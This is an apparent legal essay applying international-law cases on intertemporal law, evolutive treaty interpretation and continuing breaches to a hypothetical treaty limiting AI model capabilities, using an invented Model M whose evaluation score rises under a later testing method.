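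The award illustrates the distinction but doesn't firmly establish it as law. Neither government argued that the intertemporal rule barred later evidence. They disagreed about unsupported statements and documents filed late, and Huber answered that an arbitrator may weigh the evidence freely unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The Chagos opinion gives some additional support, because the Court used a later document to establish what the law had been, which is a bolder step than using a later measurement to establish a fact. Wheatley points out that international law exists because States and lawyers think and act as though it does, whereas mountains exist regardless. In this respect, a fixed set of weights is more like a mountain than like law.

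The records of the Treaty of Paris negotiations do not show that anyone in 1898 examined the status of Palmas in particular. That ignorance did not matter in 1928, when Huber held that the island had been Dutch all along and that Spain had had no title to cede. The first branch protects a State from rules that did not yet exist, but not from facts it had not discovered. A treaty can protect a State from undiscovered facts by requiring only reasonable care, but that protection comes from the obligation the parties chose.

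### When the method is part of the rule

M's home State has a better reply. It could argue that a percentage means nothing without a test, so the method is part of the limit. M scores 38% by the company's methods and 61% by the new one, so a 50% limit is stricter under the new method than under the old ones. Applying that stricter limit to a release in June 2028 would therefore amount to applying new law.

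Whether this works depends on the wording. It is correct under a fixed-test limit, which is like a treaty that cedes only the islands on an attached map. A later survey cannot add to those islands, though it could show that a forgotten island was included if the treaty had ceded every island inside certain lines. Under a fixed-test limit, the named method defines what the treaty prohibits, so if the parties substitute the new method in 2029, they have amended the treaty. The same is true of a named list of tasks, such as the one METR revised before it scored GPT-5 again.

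The reply fails under a latent-capability limit, because the prohibition covers any possible method, known or unknown. It therefore covered the method of March 2029 from the beginning, and the model already had the prohibited capability at release, even though nobody had yet found the method.

"Can be picked by a competent locksmith" is a different standard, though, and it resembles the reasonable-effort limit. Under that limit, the reply is partly right. If competent testers could have used the method in June 2028, the 61% is late evidence of what they would have found. If the method was beyond their reach, a tribunal that counts the 61% against the release is judging the testers of 2028 by a method of 2029, which conflicts with the first branch.

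Even then, the 61% may be useful as a reason for the tribunal to ask whether some method already known in June 2028 would have taken M above 50%. One possibility is a larger token budget, which alone could produce a rise of this size. If the older method were run for the first time in 2030, the result would be new evidence of whether M met the old standard, and the State could not dismiss it as new law.

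One could still argue that "reasonable" was always meant to change with the science. That is a question of interpretation, which courts considered in the San Juan River and Iron Rhine cases. The Institut de Droit International left it open. Under its resolution, when a treaty uses a concept without defining it, the usual methods of interpretation decide whether the concept takes its meaning from the time of drafting or the time of application. The resolution also recommends that every international instrument address such problems expressly. For M, the parties could do this in one sentence, by agreeing either that a result counts against a release whenever someone obtains it, or that only methods published before the release count.

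### A limit cut to 35%

In the lowered-limit variant, the law changes rather than the evidence. The parties cut the limit in January 2029, and M's old score of 38% is now too high.

Under the first branch, the 35% limit cannot make the release a breach, because the limit was 50% when M was released on 1 June 2028. Under the 1975 resolution, a ban on release is a rule about a single fact, so it applies only to releases that occur while it is in force. If a ministry licensed M, the licence is also judged by the law of its time, because a rule on whether a legal act is lawful applies to acts performed while that rule is in force.

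The State may still be in breach. Under a latent-capability limit, M was over the original 50% limit at release, and the result of March 2029 can still prove it. A claimant should rely on that limit, not the new one. If the company releases M again after January 2029, perhaps in another country or inside a new product, that release is a new act and falls under the 35% limit, even if the weights are identical. The treaty would need to define "release" in a way that distinguishes a new release from keeping the old service running.

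Under the resolution, States may decide by common consent how far back a rule reaches, subject to any imperative rule of international law that restricts them. The parties could therefore write that the 35% limit also covers models released earlier, but the ordinary rule applies unless they do.

### Permission to keep offering a model

Suppose that M is hosted and the company still offers it in February 2029. One might argue from the second branch that the State validly permitted the service in June 2028, but that the permission continues only if it meets current law. On this argument, the permission would have lapsed because M scores 38% and the limit is 35%.

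The analogy with territory is weaker than it looks, because Huber's reasons were specific to sovereignty. A sovereign State excludes all others from its land and in return must protect their rights there, which it cannot do where it exercises no authority. In international law, permission to run an AI service is mostly the absence of a prohibition. It excludes nobody and gives the State no title against the rest of the world. On Higgins's reading, the second branch would not apply here.

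Linderfalk's wider reading makes the argument possible, but the argument still needs a new rule that regulates the continuing service. Lauterpacht wrote in 1933, in words Wheatley adopts, that rights may cease to be effective when new rules attach conditions to their continued validity. The tribunal must therefore check what the January 2029 amendment forbids. If it forbids States to allow the *release* of a model above 35%, the service may continue, because the release is over. If it forbids them to allow such a model to *remain available*, it regulates an existing situation and applies to M from January 2029, whenever that situation began. It would not make the June 2028 release unlawful.

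The old complaint about insecurity also has less force here. Spain's assumed title would have lapsed because customary law changed over centuries, whereas M's home State agreed to the 35% limit, unless the treaty allows a majority to bind the rest. The company has more reason to feel aggrieved, since it may have built a business on the older limit, but the parties can deal with that by allowing time to withdraw the model.

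Huber's second branch is harder to apply if M is open-weight. It concerned a right that its holder could maintain by acting, as Spain could have done by sending officials to Palmas. In January 2029 the State can order the company to stop distributing the weights, but nobody can recall the copies already downloaded. The State could not comply with a ban on M remaining available anywhere, so drafters would do better to limit the ban to copies that the developer controls.

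In the main example the limit stays at 50% throughout, so there is no change in the law for the second branch to apply to. The new method of March 2029 changes only what people know about M. If the State must then take a hosted M offline, that duty has to come from the original agreement.

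## The San Juan River and Iron Rhine cases: does the test improve with the science?

A treaty on AI might require a "state-of-the-art evaluation" before release, or define its limit by what competent testers can get a model to do with "reasonable effort". Neither phrase contains a date, so for Model M either could refer to the methods available in January 2028, when the agreement entered into force, June 2028, when the company released M, or 2030, when the tribunal rules. Under a reasonable-effort limit, the choice of date decides M's case if testers could use the method behind the 61% score with reasonable effort only after the release.

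International courts have met this problem mostly in old treaties whose words have changed in meaning. A court can read a word as the parties understood it when they made the treaty (contemporaneous interpretation), or use its present meaning because the parties intended the meaning to develop (evolutive interpretation). Two decisions come close to M's case: San Juan River, about tourist boats on a Central American river, and Iron Rhine, about a disused railway in the Netherlands.

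### Tourists on the San Juan River

The San Juan flows from Lake Nicaragua to the Caribbean. Along part of its course the border with Costa Rica follows the Costa Rican bank, so the water belongs to Nicaragua. The 1858 treaty that fixed this border gave Costa Rica a perpetual right of free navigation there "con objetos de comercio". In the 1990s Nicaragua began charging fees for passengers on Costa Rican boats. Costa Rica sued in 2005, and the International Court of Justice decided the case in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009).

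Nicaragua argued that "objetos" meant articles, so the right covered only boats carrying goods for sale. The Court rejected this mainly on grammar. The treaty continues "whether with Nicaragua or with the interior of Costa Rica", which makes sense after "for the purposes of commerce" but not after "with articles of trade". Nicaragua also argued that in 1858 "comercio" meant trade in goods, and that a court should keep to what the drafters meant. Costa Rica wanted the word to cover almost any dealings between people, including visits by public officials to riverside villages.

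The Court accepted neither meaning. It started from the parties' intention in 1858 and acknowledged that it had kept to original meanings in earlier cases, for example with the word "dispute" in an 1836 treaty on Morocco. But parties sometimes intend from the start that a word's meaning may change, and applying the present meaning then respects their intention. As a general rule, the Court presumes this intention if the parties used a generic term whose meaning they must have known was likely to evolve, and if the treaty is to last for a very long time or is "of continuing duration".

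"Comercio" met the test because it refers to a class of activity and the treaty had no end date. The Court therefore gave the word its present meaning and held that it covers carrying paying passengers, including tourists, but not free trips or police boats.

### Modern freight on an old railway

The Iron Rhine railway links the port of Antwerp with Germany's Ruhr region through the Dutch province of Limburg. Article XII of the 1839 treaty that settled Belgium's separation from the Netherlands allowed Belgium to have a new road or canal extended across Limburg at its own expense. In 1873 the two countries agreed on a railway instead. Regular traffic stopped in 1991. In 1998, according to Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Iron Rhine*, Belgium asked the Dutch to reopen the line because freight from Antwerp was growing. It wanted capacity for 43 trains a day, each 700 metres long and able to travel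 at 100 kilometres an hour.

The two governments disagreed over who should pay and took the dispute to a tribunal at the Permanent Court of Arbitration. The Dutch argued that such a large upgrade amounted to a new railway, which Article XII required Belgium to pay for. Belgium replied that the railway already existed, so the Netherlands had to pay for the work as maintenance.

In its 2005 award, the tribunal accepted that the intertemporal rule required it to consider the facts of 1839, when the parties expected an extension to be fairly cheap and could not have foreseen electrification or modern track and freight wagons. But the rule did not oblige the tribunal to ignore later facts that affect whether a treaty still works. The tribunal acknowledged that the case concerned only technical changes in the railway's operation and capacity, not a "conceptual or generic term". It still preferred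 an evolutive interpretation that kept the treaty effective to a strict application of the intertemporal rule. It cited, among other examples, a Rotterdam court that had applied an 1884 convention on telegraph cables to telephone cables, which did not exist when States concluded the convention.

The tribunal then turned to the purpose of Article XII, which was to give Belgium a commercial link to Germany for an unlimited time. Although the parties had probably imagined building the line only once, a right of commercial transit would be worth little without the upgrades that commerce later needs. The tribunal held that Belgium was not asking for a new line, and that Article XII still governed the conditions of the upgrade, including its cost. The Netherlands accepted that it had to restore the line to its 1991 condition. A commission of independent experts had to work out the cost of each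 remaining item before either country knew what it owed.

This award helps M's critics more than the San Juan judgment does, because it dealt with a change in technology rather than in the meaning of a word. A treaty meant to keep dangerous models off the market would soon fail if testers in 2032 could still use the methods of January 2028. However, the tribunal was deciding how an old treaty applied to a modern request, and it did not find fault with an earlier act. Nobody claimed that the Dutch had broken the treaty in the 1870s because their track could not carry the freight of 2005.

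### Objections from two judges

Two judges in the San Juan case rejected the Court's presumption but agreed that Costa Rican boats may carry tourists. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Skotnikov*, Skotnikov (2009) found no evidence that the parties had intended the meaning of "comercio" to evolve. Nicaragua was unlikely to have granted rights that would expand over time against its own interest, and a perpetual treaty can grant a right whose content never changes. The Spanish Royal Academy's dictionary of 1852 defined "comercio" mainly as buying, selling or exchanging things. Skotnikov relied instead on later practice, because Costa Rican operators had carried tourists for at least a decade without any protest from Nicaragua.

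In *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Guillaume*, Guillaume (2009) pointed out that treaties seldom state whether their terms have a fixed meaning, so courts have to rely on presumptions. He doubted that the Court had chosen the right one, since law that did not exist in 1858 could not have influenced what the parties intended. Even so, the 1858 meaning probably included passengers. In the mid-nineteenth century, emigrants travelling from the east coast of the United States to California paid boatmen to carry them on the San Juan so they could avoid sailing around South America.

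All three lines of reasoning allowed tourist boats, so the case didn't show what happens when a fixed and an evolving meaning give opposite results. *Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights*, a 2010 case note in the *American Journal of International Law*, predicted that the Court's reading of the navigation clause would matter little beyond the two countries, but the International Law Commission later used the judgment as a leading example.

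Both judges also wanted to resolve doubts in favour of Nicaragua's sovereignty, but the majority refused to read a treaty narrowly just because it limits a State's powers. *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (Opinio Juris, 2009) describes the Court as giving "short shrift" to its own earlier statements on the point. M's home State would therefore probably gain little by arguing that a release ban restricts its freedom.

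It has better arguments from consent and predictability. A government that accepts a duty to test in 2028 can estimate what the tests will cost. If the same words require a thousand times as much computing in 2035, the government may feel that it never agreed to this. Developers and regulators also need to know on the day of release whether a model complies.

These are good reasons not to judge a 2028 release by the methods of 2030, but weaker reasons to fix the required methods as of January 2028. Testers can find out which methods exist on the day they test, and a State that signs up to a "state-of-the-art" evaluation has accepted that the required methods will change. "Reasonable effort" is less explicit, but it would be odd if reasonable testers in 2032 could ignore everything published since 2028.

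### Which terms can evolve

The International Law Commission (2018) generally favours neither contemporaneous nor evolutive interpretation, but it urges some caution before a court adopts the evolutive approach. In its survey, the decisions that kept the original meaning mostly concerned specific terms, such as the "mouth" of a river, while those that accepted an evolving meaning concerned more general ones, such as "natural resources". The Commission treats the Iron Rhine award as a partial exception, because the need to keep a complex cross-border arrangement working was an important reason for letting even rather technical rules evolve.

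One treaty can contain both fixed and evolving terms. Guillaume describes a 1989 arbitration between Guinea-Bissau and Senegal over a 1960 maritime agreement. The tribunal held that the agreement divided the continental shelf as later law defined it, because the shelf was already a changing concept when the parties signed, but did not divide exclusive economic zones, which did not exist in 1960. In M's agreement, the figure of 50% and a named list of tasks would probably stay fixed, while the meaning of "reasonable effort" could evolve. The argument for evolution is stronger if the agreement has no end date than if it expires after five years.

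The test is less precise than it sounds. Torp Helmersen (2013), in *Evolutive treaty interpretation*, finds that the Court has been inconsistent about what counts as generic, and argues that evolutive interpretation is unsuited to resolving ambiguity. The San Juan judgment is consistent with that argument, because the Court used grammar and context to decide whether "objetos" meant articles or purposes. The phrase "state-of-the-art evaluation" is similarly ambiguous because it gives no date. A finding that the phrase evolves does not by itself settle whether a tribunal should use the state of the art at release or at judgment.

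The parties' conduct after signing can help to show what they intended. The UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018) reproduces the International Law Commission's conclusions on this, and Conclusion 8 applies the point to terms that may evolve. If every party to M's agreement updated its required tests each year, that would suggest they all understood "reasonable effort" as a moving standard. If they all still accepted the January 2028 tests in 2032, that would suggest they understood it as a fixed one.

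Under the conclusions, the conduct of companies and other non-State actors is not subsequent practice, though it may help in assessing what the parties do. The spread of a new method among AI developers would therefore not change the treaty's meaning, but it would still be evidence of what competent testers can do. If a treaty committee of independent experts endorsed the method, a party's silence would not be presumed to mean acceptance. A decision by a conference of the parties would carry more weight, provided it expressed real agreement about interpretation.

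The parties can change only so much in this way. The conclusions presume that parties intend to interpret a treaty rather than amend it, and note that States have not generally recognised amendment by practice. A conference could agree that "reasonable effort" includes a large token budget, but it should use the treaty's amendment procedure to lower the limit from 50% to 35%. If it adopted such guidance in 2029, it should also specify whether the guidance covers earlier releases. Otherwise a claimant could argue that the phrase had always had that meaning, and use the guidance against M.

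### New releases and old ones

If the tribunal decides that "reasonable effort" evolves, a developer that releases another model in April 2029 must take account of methods that have become available to testers by then, perhaps including the one that got 61% from M. That would not by itself make the release of M on 1 June 2028 unlawful.

In the San Juan case, the Court gave "comercio" the meaning it bears "on each occasion on which the Treaty is to be applied". For a ban on release, the natural occasion is the release. A claimant could reply that a tribunal also applies the treaty when it rules, and that the Court used the present meaning of "comercio" to judge measures Nicaragua had introduced years earlier. But the dispute was between the 1858 meaning and the present one, so the Court did not have to decide whether the word had changed between the 1990s and 2009. The Court also quoted its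 1978 Aegean Sea judgment, which linked an evolving term to the law in force "at any given time", and that wording fits the date of the act better than the date of the lawsuit.

Using the methods of 2030 would also conflict with the Island of Palmas rule. Two claims about the same release, one decided in 2028 and the other in 2030, could then have different outcomes even though both tribunals had applied the treaty correctly.

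If R(t) is again the set of methods that competent testers could reasonably use at time t, the readings compare as follows:

| Reading of "reasonable effort" | M, released in June 2028 | Another model, released in April 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed when the treaty entered into force | R(January 2028) | R(January 2028) |
| Evolving, applied at release | R(June 2028) | R(April 2029) |
| Applied at judgment | R(2030) | R(2030) |

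The choice between a fixed and an evolving meaning matters for M only if a decisive method became available between January and June 2028, but it could decide almost every case involving models released years later.

A hosted model complicates this, because the company is still providing the service when the new method appears. The Iron Rhine tribunal quoted an earlier International Court of Justice judgment that States must consider new environmental norms even "when continuing with activities begun in the past". By analogy, M's home State could not ignore the March 2029 result if it was still permitting the service. But the passage concerns new legal standards rather than new measurements, and a duty to consider the result would not necessarily require the State to shut the service down. Drafters who want M withdrawn should write that into the treaty.

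### Two clauses for Model M

A clause that fixes the methods at the release date could read:

> No party shall allow the release of a model that scores above 50% under any method within the reach of competent testers on the day of release.

A clause that follows current methods could read:

> No party shall allow a developer to release a model, or keep it in service, at any time when a method within the reach of competent testers brings its score above 50%.

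Both clauses make the State guarantee the outcome, so it cannot defend itself by showing that it took care. The results are:

| Event | Release-date clause | Current-methods clause |
|---|---|---|
| Release on 1 June 2028, if the new method was already within reach | Breach | Breach |
| Release on 1 June 2028, if it was not | No breach | No breach |
| Hosted M stays in service once the new method is within reach | Not regulated | Breach from that point |
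| The company releases the same weights again in 2030 | Breach | Breach |

The last row assumes that ordinary testers can use the method by 2030. The clauses lead to the same result for every release, including M's, and differ only over whether the service may continue. The drafters would have to add words such as "whenever discovered" to make the June 2028 release unlawful because of a method that nobody could have used then. Those words would turn the clause into a latent-capability limit.

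The current-methods clause needs a starting point for the duty to withdraw. One laboratory's result in March 2029 does not put the method within reach of competent testers generally, particularly if the laboratory keeps the details secret. The parties could agree that the duty begins when a second team repeats the result, and then allow 30 days to end the service.

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, so the duty to end a service would apply mainly to hosted models. A developer worried about a later withdrawal order might therefore prefer to publish the weights. Drafters could offset that incentive by requiring open-weight models to score well below 50% before release.

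## Belgium v. Senegal, Loizidou and Blečić: earlier releases and continuing breaches

In the early-release variant, Model M comes out in 2027, before the agreement enters into force on 1 January 2028, so the release itself cannot be a breach. But on that date a hosted M is still serving users, and copies of an open-weight M are still in circulation. Whether the agreement applies to either depends on how international law treats situations that begin before a treaty enters into force and continue afterwards. The same rules determine how long a breach lasts if the company releases M on 1 June 2028, and so whether a tribunal in 2030 can still order the State to end the breach.

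To isolate the question of timing, suppose that the agreement sets a latent-capability limit and that each party guarantees the outcome. M then exceeds the limit from the start, however much care the State took.

### Article 28 of the Vienna Convention

Article 28 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that a treaty does not apply retroactively. In *Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), the International Court of Justice described Article 28 as reflecting customary law, so it should also apply to States that never joined the Convention.

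Under Article 28, a treaty does not bind a party in relation to "any act or fact which took place" before the treaty entered into force for that party. Publishing M's weights in March 2027 would be such an act. Continued use of the copies in 2028 makes no difference, because only the date of the act matters.

The test for a situation is different, because Article 28 protects it only if it "ceased to exist" before entry into force. If the company ran M as a hosted service and closed it in November 2027, the agreement does not apply to that service. If the service is still running on 1 January 2028, Article 28 does not protect the State for the period from that date. A claimant still has to find a duty in the agreement that covers a running service, because Article 28 only limits obligations and does not create them.

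Neither rule applies if "a different intention appears from the treaty or is otherwise established". The parties could write that the limit covers models already on the market. Sometimes the nature of the treaty is enough to establish that intention. The International Law Commission (2007), in the commentary on its 2001 articles, notes that the Genocide Convention requires States to prosecute genocide whenever it happened, because that convention only declared what was already a crime. A claimant could hardly make the same argument about M, since a limit of 50% on an agreed set of tasks would be a new rule.

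The date can also differ between parties. If M's home State joins the agreement only in January 2029, a release in June 2028 predates that State's obligations under the agreement, even though the agreement already bound other States.

### Torture before 1987

The 2012 judgment in *Belgium v. Senegal* concerned Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad who was living in Senegal. Under the Convention against Torture, a State that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must submit the case to its prosecutors unless it extradites the suspect. Habré faced a complaint in Senegal in 2000, but the Senegalese courts held that they had no jurisdiction, and Senegal did not pass the necessary legislation until 2007. Belgium, which had asked Senegal to extradite Habré, sued in 2009.

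The Convention had bound Senegal since 26 June 1987, and some of the alleged torture took place before then. A judge asked both governments whether the duty to prosecute covered those earlier acts. Belgium argued that it did, because Senegal's failure to prosecute came after 1987 and the duty was procedural, meant to prevent impunity. Senegal did not deny that the duty could apply to them.

The Court nevertheless found nothing in the Convention to suggest that a party must make torture a crime, or give its courts jurisdiction over it, when the torture took place before the Convention bound that party. It concluded that the duty to prosecute did not cover those earlier acts either. Senegal was free to prosecute them, but the Convention required it to prosecute only the later ones.

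Belgium's argument was reasonable, since the conduct it complained of happened entirely while the Convention bound Senegal. The judgment shows that this may not be enough, because a duty can apply to what a State does today and still be limited to events after a certain date.

M's home State could rely on this if the agreement required parties to "withdraw any model released above the limit". The State's failure to withdraw M would come after 1 January 2028, but the release came before. The comparison works better for an open-weight M than for a hosted one, because the publication of M's weights in 2027 was over by 2028, just as a session of torture in 1985 was over by 1987. A hosted service is still running when the agreement takes effect, so Article 28 does not exclude it in the same way.

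### Completed acts, continuing acts and series of acts

Article 13 requires that an obligation bind the State at the time of the act. The International Law Commission illustrates this rule with nineteenth-century disputes over British seizures of American slave ships. An umpire held Britain responsible for the earlier seizures because it had failed to respect foreign property at a time when States still considered the slave trade lawful. The umpire did not hold Britain responsible for similar seizures made after States had prohibited the trade.

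Article 13 also means that a later change in the law does not erase a breach. If the parties raised the limit from 50% to 70% in response to the March 2029 result, M would be within the new limit, but the State would remain responsible for a release that broke the old one.

Article 14 separates completed acts from continuing ones. A completed act breaches an obligation when the State performs it, though performing it may take more than an instant. A continuing act is a breach for as long as it goes on and the obligation forbids it. The International Law Commission's examples of continuing acts include keeping a law in force contrary to a treaty, detaining a foreign official, and stationing troops in another State without its consent.

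An act does not continue merely because its effects do. The Commission points out that a torture victim may suffer long after the torture has stopped, and that an owner may feel the economic effects of an expropriation long after losing title. Such effects do not prolong the breach, though they can increase the compensation the State owes.

A separate paragraph of Article 14 deals with duties to prevent an event. If the event lasts, the breach can last too. In the Trail Smelter arbitration, about air pollution that crossed a border, the breach continued for as long as the smelter emitted the pollution. But the Commission adds that some duties aim only to stop an event from happening in the first place, and a breach of such a duty does not continue. Its example is a duty to prevent the publication of certain information. A breach of that duty will not *necessarily* continue, the Commission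 says, because publication may defeat "the whole point of the obligation". This is the closest example in the commentary to the release of open weights.

Preparation is usually not a breach. From November 1991 to October 1992, Czechoslovakia built works to divert the Danube. The International Court of Justice held that the breach occurred only when Czechoslovakia diverted the river, since it could have abandoned the works before then. Training M would likewise be preparation. If the company trained M in 2027 and released it in June 2028, the agreement covers the release even though most of the work came earlier.

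Article 15 covers composite acts, which are series of acts that a rule defines as wrongful when taken together. Genocide and apartheid are the standard examples. Once enough of the acts have occurred, the breach counts as starting with the first of them, or with the first after the obligation took effect. A limit on each release is not a rule of this kind, however many people use M. A treaty could include such a rule, for instance by forbidding a party to run a licensing system that regularly approves models above the limit. M's release might then be the first of several that together make up one breach. If M came out in 2027, the tribunal would have to start counting with the next release, but it could still consider M as evidence of how the system worked.

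### A property in Cyprus

Two judgments about people who lost their homes or land show how hard it can be to tell a continuing act from a lasting effect. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights heard the case of Titina Loizidou, a Cypriot who had been unable to reach her property in northern Cyprus since the Turkish invasion of 1974. The Court could judge Turkey only for what happened after 22 January 1990.

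According to the International Law Commission's account, Turkey argued that Loizidou had lost the property in 1985, when the constitution of the "Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus" expropriated it. If so, the taking was complete five years before the Court had jurisdiction. The Court refused to give that constitution legal effect, in light of international law and UN Security Council resolutions. Loizidou therefore still owned the property, and the Court found a continuing violation because keeping her out after January 1990 interfered with her ownership.

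The Commission counted six of the seventeen judges as disagreeing in substance on this point. One dissent would have upheld Turkey's objection because the Court's jurisdiction covered only later matters. That view has some force, since Loizidou's position in 1990 was much the same as it had been in 1974. The majority's answer depended on rejecting the expropriation, because if the 1985 constitution had validly transferred the property, her later exclusion would have been a lasting effect of a completed act.

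### A flat in Zadar

In *Blečić v. Croatia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights reached the opposite result. Krstina Blečić had held a protected tenancy of a flat in Zadar since 1953. In July 1991 she went to spend the summer with her daughter in Rome. War then reached Zadar, and a man broke into the flat with his family and stayed. In February 1992 the municipality sued to end her tenancy because she had been away for more than six months. She lost twice and won on appeal each time, but Croatia's Supreme Court ruled against her on 15 February 1996.

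The European Convention on Human Rights took effect for Croatia on 5 November 1997. Two years later the Constitutional Court rejected Blečić's last complaint, and she argued that this decision brought her case within the Convention.

In Blečić, the European Court of Human Rights held by eleven votes to six that it had no jurisdiction. The majority identified the exact time of the interference as February 1996, when the judgment ending Blečić's tenancy became final under Croatian law. The Constitutional Court had only allowed that loss to stand. Blečić also argued that she was in a continuing situation because she could not go home, but the majority held that depriving someone of a home is in principle an instantaneous act. It added that the Convention does not specifically oblige States to redress wrongs done before they joined. If a failed remedy could bring those earlier wrongs within the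 Court's jurisdiction, a State would in effect have to apply the Convention to them.

The majority drew on *Phosphates in Morocco*, a 1938 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice. Italy had complained about a 1925 French decision that dispossessed some Italian nationals, but France had accepted the court's jurisdiction only for disputes about facts from 1931 onwards. Italy relied on France's later refusal to remedy the dispossession. The court held that this refusal merely left the 1925 act in place.

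Judge Loucaides, joined by five others, thought the majority had chosen the wrong date, because the Constitutional Court could have quashed the 1996 judgment and so the loss became irreversible only in 1999. Judge Zupančič objected that the Constitutional Court's decision was as necessary to the loss as the Supreme Court's. He asked what the majority would have done if Blečić had won in the Supreme Court and lost in the Constitutional Court. He also found it inconsistent to require applicants to complain to a constitutional court first and then treat that court's answer as irrelevant to timing. Judge Cabral Barreto agreed with both and added that governments should normally raise such objections earlier.

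The dissenters have a good point about the facts, because a judgment that another court can still quash is an odd example of a definitive act. But Loucaides accepted that a later lawsuit does not revive an interference that was complete before any proceedings began, as M's release would be. So even on the dissenters' view, if the State refused to act on a claimant's March 2029 complaint about an open-weight M, the refusal would not turn the old release into a new breach.

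A separate duty to investigate could change that. In 2001, the European Court of Human Rights refused to examine Romania's investigation of killings from before ratification. A majority took a less strict view in *Šilih v. Slovenia* (2009), accepting jurisdiction over a complaint that the authorities had not dealt diligently with two parents' claim about their son's death. Judges Bratza and Türmen dissented, citing *Blečić*. Judge Erönen later dissented in *Varnava and Others v. Turkey*, where the majority also accepted jurisdiction over disappearances. Under the newer approach, an AI treaty that required States to investigate credible reports about any model in use could apply to a model released in 2027. The breach would then be the failure to investigate in 2029, and the release would remain lawful.

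### Hosted and open-weight releases

A hosted M looks like Loizidou's case. M stays available only while the company keeps the servers running, and the State could order the company to stop on any day. The company's conduct is not in itself attributable to the State, but the State's failure to stop the company continues for as long as the treaty requires the State to act and it does not.

The release of an open-weight M looks more like Blečić's case. Publishing the weights is a completed act, and the copies on other people's computers are effects that remain without anyone doing anything further.

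These comparisons are useful, but the wording of the treaty can override them. The International Law Commission says that whether an act continues depends partly on the obligation. As in the lowered-limit variant, a ban on "release" alone does not cover the service that follows, so the breach is probably complete on the first day even for a hosted M. A claimant could reply that an expropriation needs no further work once title has passed, whereas a service stops unless someone runs it. That is true, but a continuing service is a continuing breach only if the treaty prohibits the service.

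Drafters who want to cover the service should therefore ban "making available" instead. The results would be:

| Model M | Ban on release | Ban on making available |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted, released on 1 June 2028 | Completed breach on that day | Continuing breach until the service ends |
| Open-weight, released on 1 June 2028 | Completed breach on that day | Continuing breach while the company offers the files |
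| Hosted, released in 2027 | No breach | Continuing breach from 1 January 2028 |
| Open-weight, released in 2027 | No breach | Continuing breach from 1 January 2028, if the company still offers the files |

The "making available" column assumes that the agreement has no exception for models already in service. Negotiators might well want one, because otherwise every party with an over-limit model on the market would be in breach on the day the agreement took effect, perhaps without knowing it.

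### Download pages, copies and new versions

The table treats an open-weight M as partly continuing because a release of weights usually has two parts. The company publishes the files, then leaves them on a server for others to download. If the State or a company under its control owns that server, the State can have the files removed at any time, and more people can download them each day that it does not.

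The State could answer with the Commission's example of published information, arguing that once a few thousand people have copies, removing the original changes little, so the prohibition lost its purpose at the start. This is a fair argument about a ban on release, but it is weaker against a ban on making the model available, which the company breaks with the thousandth download as well as the first. The other copies are also harder to find than the argument implies. An official download page gives later users a convenient source and some assurance that the files are genuine.

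Copies that other people hold are harder to deal with. If the agreement required parties to prevent *anyone* in their territory from making M available, the State would have to find and close other download sites, and if it had to guarantee success, it would be in permanent breach. It might plead force majeure, but under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (text from the Centre for International Law, 2001), that defence fails if the State caused the situation by its own conduct or assumed the risk of it. A State that joined the agreement while thousands of copies of M were in circulation might well have assumed that risk. A duty to take reasonable measures against such sites would be more realistic, as would an order to delete the developer's copies, much as UN inspectors ordered Iraq to destroy existing missiles.

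Publishing a new open-weight version is a new act, like releasing the same weights again. Hosted models are a less clear case, because a company may change the weights behind the same product name. Suppose it released M in 2027 and replaced the weights in February 2028. If the replacement doesn't count as a release, a company could release a weak model before the treaty takes effect and later swap in a strong one. But if every small correction counts as a release, M loses its protection with the first routine update, and the company has a reason not to fix known faults.

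A treaty could count a change as a new release if it uses more than a stated amount of further training, or if it raises M's score on the agreed tasks by more than, say, five points. The amount of training is easier to verify after the fact. A score threshold would have the original problem, because a better method might later show that the update added more ability than anyone measured.

### Stopping the breach and repairing the damage

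Article 30 requires a State to cease a continuing wrongful act. In *Belgium v. Senegal*, the International Court of Justice held by fourteen votes to two that Senegal had breached the duty to prosecute and was still in breach. It unanimously ordered Senegal to submit Habré's case to its prosecutors without further delay or extradite him. If a treaty banned making a model available, a tribunal could similarly order M's home State to end a hosted service.

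Senegal's excuses would not help M's home State either. The Court held that neither lack of money nor the late adoption of legislation justified the delay. A government could not defend itself by saying that its laws gave no ministry the power to take a model offline. A State would be wise to pass a law granting that power before the agreement enters into force.

If the breach is complete, a tribunal cannot order the State to cease it, but the obligation still binds the State. The United Nations' *Article 29. Continued duty of performance* explains that even a State that has made full reparation must keep performing the obligation it broke. M's home State would have to prevent the next prohibited release, though not necessarily end the current service.

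The tribunal might still order an end to the service as restitution, a form of reparation. Restitution means restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act, unless that is materially impossible or far too burdensome. Before the release, nobody outside the company could use M, so restitution for a hosted M could mean taking it offline, even under a treaty that bans only release. For an open-weight M, full restitution is impossible, so other States would have to accept compensation or a formal acknowledgement of the breach.

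A continuing breach lasts for a definite period. If the agreement bans making M available and the State ends the hosted service on 1 April 2029, the breach has lasted ten months. The State owes reparation for damage caused in all ten, even though nobody knew for the first nine that M was over the limit. If the company had released M in 2027, the period would start on 1 January 2028 and last fifteen months. The International Law Commission states that a tribunal cannot award compensation for the time before an obligation took effect. The European Commission of Human Rights followed the same principle in the Cyprus dispute. According to Necatigil's *The Loizidou Case* (1999), it declared complaints about the period before 29 January 1987 inadmissible because Turkey had accepted individual complaints only from that date.

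Duration also affects how serious a breach is. In the Rainbow Warrior arbitration, France had agreed to keep two of its agents on a Pacific island for three years but failed to return them after they left. The tribunal called this a continuous breach and said its length had a considerable bearing on reparation.

A State does not necessarily owe less for a completed breach than for a continuing one. If a criminal uses a downloaded copy of M in an attack in 2030, the damage may be a consequence of the release on 1 June 2028, even though the breach ended that day. A short breach involving open weights could therefore lead to many claims against the State.

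Claimants would still have to connect the damage to the breach. James Crawford, who led the Commission's work when it completed the articles in 2001, explains in *The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility* that tribunals exclude damage that is too remote. They have variously asked whether the damage was direct, foreseeable or close enough to the act, and may also ask whether it was the kind of harm the rule was meant to prevent. These tests could give different results for M. If the method behind the 61% score was unknown in June 2028, nobody could have foreseen then that M would help an attacker, but preventing such attacks may have been the main reason for the limit.

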